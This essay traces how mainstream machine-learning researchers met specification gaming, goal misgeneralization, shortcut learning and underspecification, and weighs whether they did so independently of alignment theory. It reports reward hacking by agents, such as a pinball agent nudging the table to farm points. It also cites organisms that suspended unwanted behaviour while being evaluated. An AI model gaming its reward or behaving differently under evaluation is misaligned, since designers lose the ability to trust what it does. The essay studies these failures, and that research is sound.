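# Independent discovery of alignment-like failures in mainstream machine learning

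## The failures in question, and what counts as finding them independently

In machine learning, engineers fit a program, called a model, to data instead of writing out its rules. A model can fail in a way that ordinary software seldom does, by skilfully performing a task other than the one its designers intended. Some researchers came to such failures through alignment theory, in which people reason in advance about how AI systems might come to pursue goals their designers did not intend. Practitioners, meaning researchers and engineers whose work was not prompted by alignment theory, met the same kind of failure while building image classifiers, driving systems and game-playing programs.

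How we judge alignment theory depends partly on how far practitioners got on their own. If they were going to study these failures anyway, alignment theorists foresaw research the field would have done without them, but if practitioners noticed the failures and moved on, the theory may have given researchers a reason to return to them.

### Learning, testing and distribution shift

In supervised learning, engineers collect examples labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model's answers agree with the given ones. A spam filter learns this way from emails that people have already sorted. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions, and a formula scores them with a number called the reward instead of supplying right answers. The algorithm then makes high-reward actions more likely, much as a player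 without a manual learns a video game from the score. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy.

Engineers judge a supervised model mainly by a held-out test, in which they count its errors on examples kept out of training. The test catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But the held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, and the data the model meets in use may not. A spam filter that passed its test on office mail may do badly at a pharmacy, where legitimate messages are full of drug names. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and what the model meets later a distribution shift. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which do very poorly on noisy ones and often remain highly confident. Some of them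 had seen this in systems they had trained themselves.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the problem in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Training picks one function f_θ, with parameters θ, from a large family according to its score on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on that data but give different answers on later data. The engineers cannot tell from the training score which one they have. The result depends on the tendency of the model and the algorithm to favour some solutions over others, known as inductive bias, and on chance factors such as the random numbers from which training started.

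### Two ways to fail

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their argument with a fictional robot that cleans an office. A similar robot that cleans a school at night can illustrate both failures relevant here.

Suppose the engineers reward the robot for every gram of dirt that enters its dustbin. The robot learns to empty the bin onto the corridor floor and vacuum up the same dirt again and again, which satisfies the objective as written but leaves the school dirty. This is specification gaming, behaviour that meets the stated objective but defeats the designer's intent. When the stated objective is a reward, researchers usually call it reward hacking. More training would not fix the problem because, as Amodei and colleagues observed, a wrong objective leads to bad results even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

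The trouble with the dustbin is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the idea in 1975 in writing about British monetary policy. Amodei and colleagues applied it to a cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more uses more bleach, so bleach use looks like a fair proxy (a measurable stand-in) for cleanliness, but the link breaks if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, because it can pour the bleach down the drain. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the pattern across a wide range of reinforcement-learning environments. It also cites a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that a reward which counts only some of the things the designer cares about can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. The law's age matters for the history because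 a practitioner could have learned it from economics without reading any alignment theory.

The engineers then repair the reward. A caretaker inspects the building each morning, and the robot earns a point only for each dirty room it has cleaned. During the training weeks, teachers leave the doors open in rooms they have used and shut the rest, so every dirty room has an open door. The robot could earn full marks by learning to clean dirty rooms or by learning to clean rooms with open doors. If it has learned the rule about doors, nobody will know until the holidays, when the caretaker opens the clean rooms to air them and shuts the dusty ones. The robot then cleans the rooms that are already clean and skips the dusty ones. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues distinguished the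 two failures by their feedback, which is wrong in some way in specification gaming but is correct in goal misgeneralization and fits more than one goal.

One of their examples shows this with arithmetic rather than a neural network. Alice's software assistant ranks flights by adding up three weighted features, which are the price, the number of stops, and whether she must fly at night. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In one training choice, she picks a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her true weights give these flights −10, −12 and −13, so the non-stop flight wins. But weights of 1, −5 and 2, which describe somebody who enjoys paying more and flying at night, give 9, 1 and 3, so the non-stop flight still wins. Both sets of weights also fit the other training choice. An assistant that learned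 the wrong weights would therefore get both training choices right, but would then book the flight Alice likes least from a new list.

Some failures under distribution shift are of a different kind. Floor polish might make the school robot's wheels slip, so that it spins on the spot and cleans nothing. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call this capability misgeneralization, since the system no longer acts competently. They keep it separate because a remedy for one kind of failure can make the other worse. Suppose a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring each prediction. Better predictions should make it less clumsy, but if the scoring is skewed, they could also help it reach the wrong goal more efficiently.

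It can be hard to tell which failure a real system shows, because that requires knowing what the training feedback was, and outsiders often do not. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that the ratings had mostly concerned innocent questions, so the model could have learned to be informative whatever the request. That would be goal misgeneralization. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the feedback itself was faulty. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were probably quite noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

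### The theory, 2014 to 2019

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine achieving its stated goal in a way its programmers did not foresee. John Danaher, who summarised the argument for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, recounts the best-known example, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. If the AI is forbidden to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. This is specification gaming, as defined above, by a machine far more capable than any that existed at the time.

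Bostrom reached the idea by argument, and it was already old. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group that worked through the book in 2014, traces it to genies and King Midas, and finds it applied to AI by 1947, in the story *With Folded Hands*. In the discussion under the notes, a reader asked for more information about the behaviour occurring in practice. A 2002 paper, later cited by Amodei and colleagues, had already described a circuit that was evolved to keep time but instead picked up radio emissions from a nearby computer. One reader's question proves little about a whole community, but it fits the judgement of Ngo and colleagues that most earlier writing on the subject relied on abstract concepts, particularly those of classical AI, without grounding them in modern machine learning.

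In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast the worry as a list of research problems in the ordinary language of machine learning. The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described a "Futurist Community" of academics and non-profits as separate from their own field, and thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) argued that even when the reward is correct, a trained model might itself be searching for ways to meet a different objective.

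### Noticing, describing, producing

Failures like these are discovered in steps, so asking who discovered one is too coarse. Someone notices that the school robot is emptying its bin in the corridor. Someone else, perhaps years later, describes the general pattern, which is that a system rewarded through a proxy will tend to exploit the gap between the proxy and the goal. And someone produces the failure on purpose, for instance by building a mock school, controlling which doors stand open, and comparing robots trained with and without the coincidence. Such an experiment can show whether the failure appears and disappears with its suspected cause, which a chance sighting usually can't.

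A field can notice a failure many times without ever producing it deliberately, because provoking a failure is worthwhile only if its instances share general causes. Amodei and colleagues thought that instances of reward hacking do. They considered the objection that each instance is one designer's mistake, to be fixed by writing a better objective next time, and conceded that this approach works tolerably for simple systems. For example, a company whose advertising software has an obviously broken feedback loop can catch the problem in testing, or replace the software and lose some revenue. An engineer in that position would fix the bug and see little reason to reproduce it in a laboratory. Amodei and colleagues noted that work on reward hacking had so far been mainly theoretical, and asked for experiments that would induce it.

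Theorists can also stop short, describing a failure without demonstrating it in an experiment. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated their argument with an imagined maze in which every door seen in training is red, so that an agent might learn to seek red things instead of doors. Researchers demonstrated failures of this kind in trained agents in 2022. Researchers outside alignment also produce failures deliberately. In a 2016 paper about explaining what classifiers do, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, intentionally using only wolves photographed in snow, and it learned to detect snow.

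A failure produced on purpose is also weak evidence of how likely such failures are in practice. Shah and colleagues admitted this about many of their own examples, which they had designed to display goal misgeneralization. Failures that practitioners stumbled on while trying to build something else are better evidence, although people report the striking ones and forget the rest.

### Evidence of independence

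A discovery counts as independent if, as far as the documents show, alignment theory did not prompt the finder. Dates are the simplest evidence, since Bostrom's 2014 book cannot have influenced a finding published in 2002. But the book is only a convenient marker. Amodei and colleagues cite technical writing on the control of AI from 2010, and a practitioner could have come across such work before the book made the subject famous.

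Citations can help establish independence if we check who is citing whom. Shah and colleagues relabelled several practitioners' findings as goal misgeneralization, including a skin-lesion classifier that responded to rulers in the photographs. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which digital organisms evolved to suspend an unwanted behaviour while being evaluated. In both papers, alignment researchers are borrowing from practitioners, and the new label is no evidence of what the practitioners had in mind. When practitioners don't cite alignment research, that is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because people read and discuss work without citing it.

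Funding and acknowledgements sometimes show whether a discovery was independent. Hubinger and colleagues state that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, supported their research, so their paper is clearly not a case of practitioners coming across the failure by accident. The evidence for *Concrete Problems* is more mixed. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, had a grant from a programme of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with such risks, and the acknowledgements thank Jeff Dean and Ian Goodfellow, leading figures in mainstream machine learning, alongside the philosopher Toby Ord. Stated motive is often the best evidence. A team that wanted to diagnose pneumonia and found that the failure prevented it had sufficient reason to report the failure without any theory of misaligned machines.

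That thank-you list is also a record of contact. From 2016 onwards, people who worried about alignment and people who built image classifiers or game-playing agents could be colleagues in the same laboratory, and a paper's question might come from a conversation that its references didn't mention. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and earlier finds deserve more weight than later ones. In a case from 2022, one team had trained an agent alongside an expert partner and found that it went on following a partner that led it to the wrong places. The team suggested training with a wider range of partners. Ed Hughes, one of its members, then alerted Shah and colleagues, who presented the agent as goal misgeneralization found "in the wild". The team had not set out to create the failure, but we cannot tell from an acknowledgement whether Hughes would have singled it out had he never heard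 of alignment theory.

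## Image and language models that learn the wrong cue

Psychologists documented an animal relying on the wrong cue long before engineers saw neural networks do the same. Early in the twentieth century, a horse named Hans seemed to understand spoken questions and do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that a careful examination found Hans was watching for slight changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when he couldn't see it.

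Hans gave the right answers, but people were wrong about how he did it, and counting his correct answers would not have revealed their mistake. Machine-learning researchers now use "Clever Hans" to describe a model that solves its task through a cue its designers did not intend. The cue works because of a spurious correlation, a link between some feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A decision rule that relies on such a link is called a shortcut. It scores well on the standard test but fails when conditions change.

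### The tank story

Computer scientists tell a story about researchers who train a neural network to find tanks in photographs for an army. The network sorts the photographs perfectly. Then someone notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others in sunshine, so the network has learned to recognise the weather rather than tanks.

The writer Gwern Branwen searched for years for the original report of the tank story, without success, and collected the contradictory retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The network responds to clouds in one version and to the angle of the shadows in another. In a third, told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, it responds to the darkness of a roll of film that had been developed differently. The task also varies, from finding hidden tanks to telling American tanks from Russian ones. The blog post *Detecting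 Tanks* quotes a 1992 article that already calls the story a "legend".

Little of the story about the tank-detecting network is documented. Branwen traces it to a conference in the 1960s, where somebody presented early work on detecting tanks with a neural network. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin later recalled making the remark. According to Branwen, the research then became classified and nobody followed up on the question, but the researchers had assembled their training pictures in a way that avoided the problem.

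Minsky also told a story from his own experience about a friend in Italy whose perceptron, an early and simple neural network, could tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky leafed through the scores and noticed that one set usually had a single whole note in the bottom corner of the page, while the other had four quarter notes. The friend checked and found that the perceptron had been using that difference. Minsky told the story in 2011, decades after the event, so he may have misremembered details. He said "We thought it was very funny" and mentioned no further research.

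Alignment theorists took the tank story from this folklore. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, used it in 2008 to illustrate a basic problem of supervised learning and warned that it might not be true. Branwen started looking for the source because a real case would have been very useful to AI safety researchers.

### A tag in the corner of the picture

A well-documented case came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on the photographs' twenty categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics about the small patterns in an image and takes a weighted sum of them. The other was a deep neural network (one with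 many layers) that had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking the horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45 for the older model and 81.60 for the deep network.

To find out what these scores rested on, the team used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's output, say a score of 6 for "horse", and works backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If two units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit that holds 6, they receive 4 and 2. At the end every pixel has a share R_p, and the shares add up to the original output:

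Σ R_p = f(x)

Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap of the parts of the picture that counted.

The deep network's heatmaps covered the horse and its rider, while the older model's were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's copyright tag. The tag appeared in both the training and test pictures, so relying on it also improved the model's score on the held-out test, and researchers missed the tags for almost a decade.

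A heatmap only suggests which cue a model uses, so the team tested the models by altering the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse. The older model also relied on the water at the bottom of the picture to recognise boats, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

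The deep network had also learned a shortcut, so the problem was not limited to the outdated design. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the deep network's better performance partly to ImageNet, which has more variety than PASCAL VOC. But a program they wrote to group similar heatmaps revealed a shortcut that people inspecting the heatmaps by eye had missed. The network accepted only square pictures, so engineers had filled out the edges by repeating the border pixels. Around an aeroplane this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network used as part of its evidence for "aeroplane". When the team filled the edges differently, the network's output changed strongly.

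The same paper describes an agent that learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table to keep the ball running over a scoring switch indefinitely. The nudges were gentle enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. Lapuschkin and colleagues presented both the horse classifier and the pinball agent as doing what people would call cheating. But only the pinball agent's behavior was specification gaming, because the game's score rewarded the nudging. The labels on the horse pictures were correct and fitted both the intended rule and the one the classifier learned.

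### X-rays that identified the hospital

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in a 2018 medical study. A classifier detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a hospital-specific metal token on the scan. It could then predict pneumonia fairly well by using how common the disease was at each hospital.

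In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 scans from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10 of 1,000 from another do. A rule that ignores the lungs could rate every scan from the first hospital as more suspicious than every scan from the second. If one sick and one healthy patient are picked at random, with a coin toss to decide when both come from the same hospital, the rule will rate the sick patient higher about 78 per cent of the time. At a third hospital, where every scan carries the same token, it will do no better than chance.

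### Sentences that share their words

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at heatmaps. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, instead predicted a shortcut and then built a test that any model using it would fail. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by understanding the sentences, or by noticing that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

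"Right for the Wrong Reasons" describes three shortcuts a model might learn when judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another. The model might assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken run of its words (subsequence), or any complete grammatical part of it (constituent). These shortcuts seemed plausible because in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, examples that support them far outnumber those that contradict them. The contradicting examples were also weak evidence against the shortcuts. Of the 261 that contradict lexical overlap, 133 have "not" or a similar word in the premise but not in the other sentence, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

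The test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. The table shows McCoy and colleagues' results for BERT, then one of the best language models, after they trained it further on MNLI. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Shortcut | A wrong inference it leads to | MNLI examples for and against | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
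|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT had scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test. The low figures in the last column are more informative than a score of 50 per cent would have been, because random guessing would score about 50 per cent, while a model that scores 4 per cent is consistently applying a wrong rule. When the only difference between the two sentences was that subject and object were swapped, BERT got none right. Three other models with quite different designs mostly scored below 10 per cent where the shortcuts failed.

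The difficulty of the sentences alone does not explain the models' lopsided errors. The team tested some of them on 95 paid online workers, who averaged 76 per cent, and on three linguists, who averaged 97 per cent. The workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on both halves of HANS, scoring 75 per cent where the premise implied the hypothesis and 77 per cent where it didn't.

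BERT probably had the grammar the task requires, because other researchers had found that it did well on tasks that depend on telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues also retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new sentence pairs built like those in HANS. It then scored 100 per cent on every part of the test, and its MNLI score stayed about the same. So BERT could have learned the intended rule from the start, but training on MNLI alone did little to favour that rule.

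The repair was less complete than those scores suggest. In a further experiment, the team left some sentence types out of the new training examples and then tested BERT on them. BERT did well on some types but failed every example in which a passive premise implied the hypothesis. It had probably learned a new shortcut, because none of the passive premises in the new training examples implied their hypotheses. On another team's set of comparative sentences, where the original shortcut gave the wrong answer, the extra training raised BERT's score from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

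BERT came out in 2018, and its results on HANS do not show how often a language model of 2026 relies on word overlap. The test still shows how to separate two rules that an ordinary test set cannot distinguish.

### One name for many failures

Geirhos and colleagues gathered dozens of such cases, from image recognition to hiring software, and argued that all of them are symptoms of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. They explained it with a toy task in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

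Most of the rules a network could follow to tell stars from moons are useless, such as answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel, since both shapes are white. A smaller set of rules gets all the training pictures right. Some of these fail on new pictures, which is called overfitting, and the held-out test exposes them. The rest pass the held-out test too. They include at least three rules: going by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) and going by position, if each shape always appeared in the same parts of the picture. The designers intended the network to go by shape, which still works when size and position change. Rules that pass the held-out test but fail under such changes are called shortcuts. To tell them from the intended rule, engineers need test data that differ systematically from the training data.

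The team trained two networks on the same 4,000 pictures of stars and moons. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the other two. A fully connected network, in which each unit in the first layer receives every pixel separately, classified 100 per cent of the training pictures correctly. When the team scattered the shapes over the whole picture, it scored 51.0 per cent, because it had learned the shapes' positions and nothing useful about their appearance. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the picture, scored 100 per cent on both sets. The training method was also the same, so the difference in scores came from the networks' architecture.

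According to Geirhos and colleagues, four things make some cues easier to learn than others: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. In training data, cows usually stand on grass, so grass is a good sign of a cow, but this cue fails when the cow is on a beach. Collecting more photographs does not by itself remove the link. The loss function is the formula that measures a model's errors during training, and the usual one encourages networks to stop learning once they find a simple cue that works. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the common ones favour simple functions. When researchers showed standard networks a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, the networks classified it as an elephant. Texture had been enough to sort the training photographs, and the networks had largely ignored shape.

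Geirhos and colleagues concluded that deep networks always learn the easiest solution. This claim is nearly circular unless someone can identify the easiest solution beforehand. They partly conceded this, writing that the interaction between architecture and training method was still poorly understood and that strong claims were possible only in simple cases.

Geirhos and colleagues described the same pattern in animals and students. Rats in one laboratory found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly at best. The evidence is a conversation in the early 1990s, which the researcher Nicholas Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better attested than the tank story but still an anecdote. The student, Bob, is invented. He learns a history chapter by rote and beats a classmate who understands it,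 because the exam tests details such as how many elephants Hannibal had. The parallel with students has better support, because educational research has found that rote learning helps with multiple-choice exams and that setting essays instead discourages it. Geirhos and colleagues wanted machine learning to change its tests in a similar way, by routinely testing models on data unlike the training data.

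Geirhos and colleagues also saw that a network that relies on a shortcut may generalise very well. For example, a standard network will confidently label an abstract pattern a guitar when it has only a hint of curves and strings. They described this as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction", rather than a failure to learn or to generalise. Ngo and colleagues later drew much the same distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization. The similarity is limited because an image classifier only assigns labels, whereas the agent that alignment researchers later trained pursued coins.

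### Waterbirds and the worst group

If engineers know which cue a model may misuse, they can test for it. Waterbirds, a popular image dataset for this purpose, has four groups of pictures, which pair landbirds and waterbirds with land and water backgrounds. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes a training set of 4,795 pictures in which landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are deliberately rare.

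In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 700 show landbirds on land, 250 waterbirds on water, 30 landbirds on water and 20 waterbirds on land. A classifier that looks only at the background gets the first two groups entirely right and the last two entirely wrong, so its average accuracy is 95 per cent. A second classifier looks at the bird and is right 92 per cent of the time in every group. Anyone who compares only the averages will pick the classifier that relies on the background.

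Ordinary training makes the same choice, since it minimises the average loss over all the examples. Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked on an alternative called group distributionally robust optimisation. It computes the average loss L_g(θ) for each group g separately and looks for the parameters θ that make the largest of these as small as possible:

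min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

If the error rate is the loss, the background classifier scores 0.05 on the ordinary objective and the bird classifier scores 0.08, so the background classifier does better. On the group objective, the background classifier scores 1.00 and the bird classifier 0.08, so the bird classifier does much better. During training, the algorithm can put more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss, so the 20 waterbirds on land may count for more than the 700 landbirds on land.

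This can go wrong when the network is large enough to memorise all its training pictures. The loss is then close to zero in every group, even if the network has only memorised the pictures of rare birds and learned nothing that would help it recognise new ones. The remedy, named in the paper's subtitle, *On the Importance of Regularization for Worst-Case Generalization*, is regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data.

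The method also needs a list of the groups, so somebody has to suspect the background and record it for the training pictures before training starts. That would have been impossible for years with PASCAL VOC, because nobody had noticed the tags. Researchers made Waterbirds to produce a failure on purpose, and the code that Sagawa and colleagues released lets others change the backgrounds and group sizes.

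### What prompted the research

The work of McCoy and colleagues is the clearest case of independent discovery here. They were asking a linguist's question, whether language models learn the structure of sentences. They cite work on language processing and the psychology of reading but no alignment theory. A US National Science Foundation fellowship and a summer workshop on speech and language technology funded the research.

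Lapuschkin and colleagues argued mainly that scientists and doctors need to know how a model reaches its decisions before they can trust it. But in an appendix they mention the horse classifier together with an agent that exploited a fault in its reward, and call such cases "concrete problems on AI safety", which shows they knew of the safety research. They credit an earlier paper with finding the tag, so the safety label may have come after the discovery. The same passage mentions the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, but not that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained it badly on purpose. Branwen found a 2017 article with the same omission, and the tank story may have grown in a similar way.

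Geirhos and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* only for the term "reward hacking", in a paragraph on game-playing agents. They also cite Branwen's page on the tank. They drew their main idea from psychology and older machine learning research, including a 2009 paper on changes between training and test data and a 2011 study of bias in image collections. Both predate Bostrom's book. Most of the funding was German public research money, and some came from a US intelligence research agency.

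It is harder to tell whether Sagawa and colleagues developed group-robust training independently of alignment research. They acknowledge funding through an award from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that also supported research on the risks of advanced AI, with further support from Toyota's research institute and two fellowships. Fairness could have been reason enough for the work, since a model that does well on average may do badly for a minority of people, and other researchers were already studying that problem. The award does not show that the question came from alignment theory, but it does mean that the work cannot count as clean evidence of what practitioners would have done on their own.

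## Models with equal test scores that behave differently in use

Engineers who train the same network twice on the same data often get models with different shortcuts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They retrained models built for practical use, often changing only a random number. The copies had nearly equal test scores but behaved differently when conditions changed. The paper has forty authors, most of them at Google and a few at universities, hospitals and the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

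### Many solutions to one problem

D'Amour and colleagues studied pipelines, meaning the whole procedure that turns training data into a finished model. The usual aim of a pipeline is to find a model f with a low risk, which is its average loss on examples drawn from the training distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A model's risk is its average loss ℓ over inputs X with right answers Y. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally low risk. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and a program that must return one will return whichever its starting point leads to.

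D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from a more familiar failure, which they called structural. In one study, a classifier of skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflects the doctors' judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so a model must use the ink to get the best possible score. When a pipeline is underspecified, a model that follows the intended rule can score as well as any other, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

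Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, a population of N people consists of S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The numbers change as follows:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The parameter β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. At the start nearly everybody can catch the disease, so S is close to N and the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not to estimate β and D separately.

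Take two invented diseases. One has β = 0.25 and D = 20, and the other has β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both grow at 0.2 a day, so cases double every three and a half days and the early curves look the same. But the equations also imply that the share of people infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

This comes to 48 per cent for the first disease and 4.5 per cent for the second. In a city of a million people, the forecasts are for about 478,000 and 45,000 people ill at once.

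In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The team had generated the data from these same equations, so the form of the model was correct. The forecast depended on the value of D where the fitting procedure happened to start. In practice, epidemiologists narrow the choice of parameter values with outside knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

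### Fifty copies of one network

A neural network has too many parameters to write out the equivalent solutions like this, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters. They checked that the copies scored almost equally on the held-out test, then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-out test does not cover. To decide whether a difference counted as underspecification, they considered whether it was large, whether the held-out score failed to predict it, and whether it was systematic rather than noise.

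For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common baseline, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a much larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 separate times. One stress test used ImageNet pictures degraded by effects such as pixelation. Another used ObjectNet, a set of pictures showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

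| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the fifty ResNets would be about half a point apart on ordinary pictures and about eleven points apart on pixelated ones. The spread is much smaller on pictures with altered brightness and on ObjectNet, so the seed's effect depends on the type of change. BiT, a larger network trained on more data, had better average scores on every test, but its copies still varied, and on pictures with altered contrast they differed more than the ResNets did.

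The medical experiments are closer to real use but smaller. One model detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team made ten copies with different random starting values for the last stage of training and tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the probability that sampling noise alone would produce so large a difference was 0.007. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities of disease for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth.

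D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between the copies on some skin types than it did overall. Chance could explain the variation for type 2 on the six-type scale doctors use (p = 0.29), but it was a less likely explanation for type 4 (p = 0.03). The researchers called these results exploratory, and one p-value of 0.03 among several tests is weak evidence.

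Language models also differed in how far they followed a recognisable wrong rule. The team trained BERT from scratch five times and then trained each version on MNLI 20 separate times, which gave 100 models. All scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on one of the standard MNLI tests. Their scores varied far more on HANS, the test that McCoy and colleagues built to catch reliance on shared words, and a model's MNLI score was almost uncorrelated with its HANS score (a rank correlation of 0.07). On another task, rating how similar two sentences are, the team measured how closely a model's ratings for sentences such as "a doctor is walking" tracked the real share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models whose test results lay between 0.87 and 0.90, so a model could do well on the task without relying heavily on the link between gender and profession.

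### Why the held-out test cannot choose

Training several copies and keeping the one with the best test score does not solve this problem, because the held-out examples come from the training distribution. The test therefore estimates R_P(f), on which the copies are equal, and a bigger test would estimate it more precisely but still not separate them. The small gaps between their scores are mostly due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that the ResNets' scores on ordinary ImageNet varied about as much as they would if errors were distributed among the copies at random, so an engineer who picks the top scorer is choosing almost arbitrarily.

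Models with equal test scores can give different answers on the same inputs. Two ResNets from the same pipeline disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures. They made about the same number of mistakes, but on different pictures.

Alignment theorists similarly argue that good behaviour in training does not settle which goal a system has learned. Training scores the school robot only in term time, just as the usual pipeline measures risk only on P. The robot that learned about dirt and the one that learned about doors are therefore equally good solutions, and another week of testing in term time would not separate them. The difference between them shows up in the holidays, much as the difference between the eye models showed up with the fifth camera. Shah and colleagues named two influences, inductive bias and chance, and the seed experiments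 isolate chance by varying only the seed.

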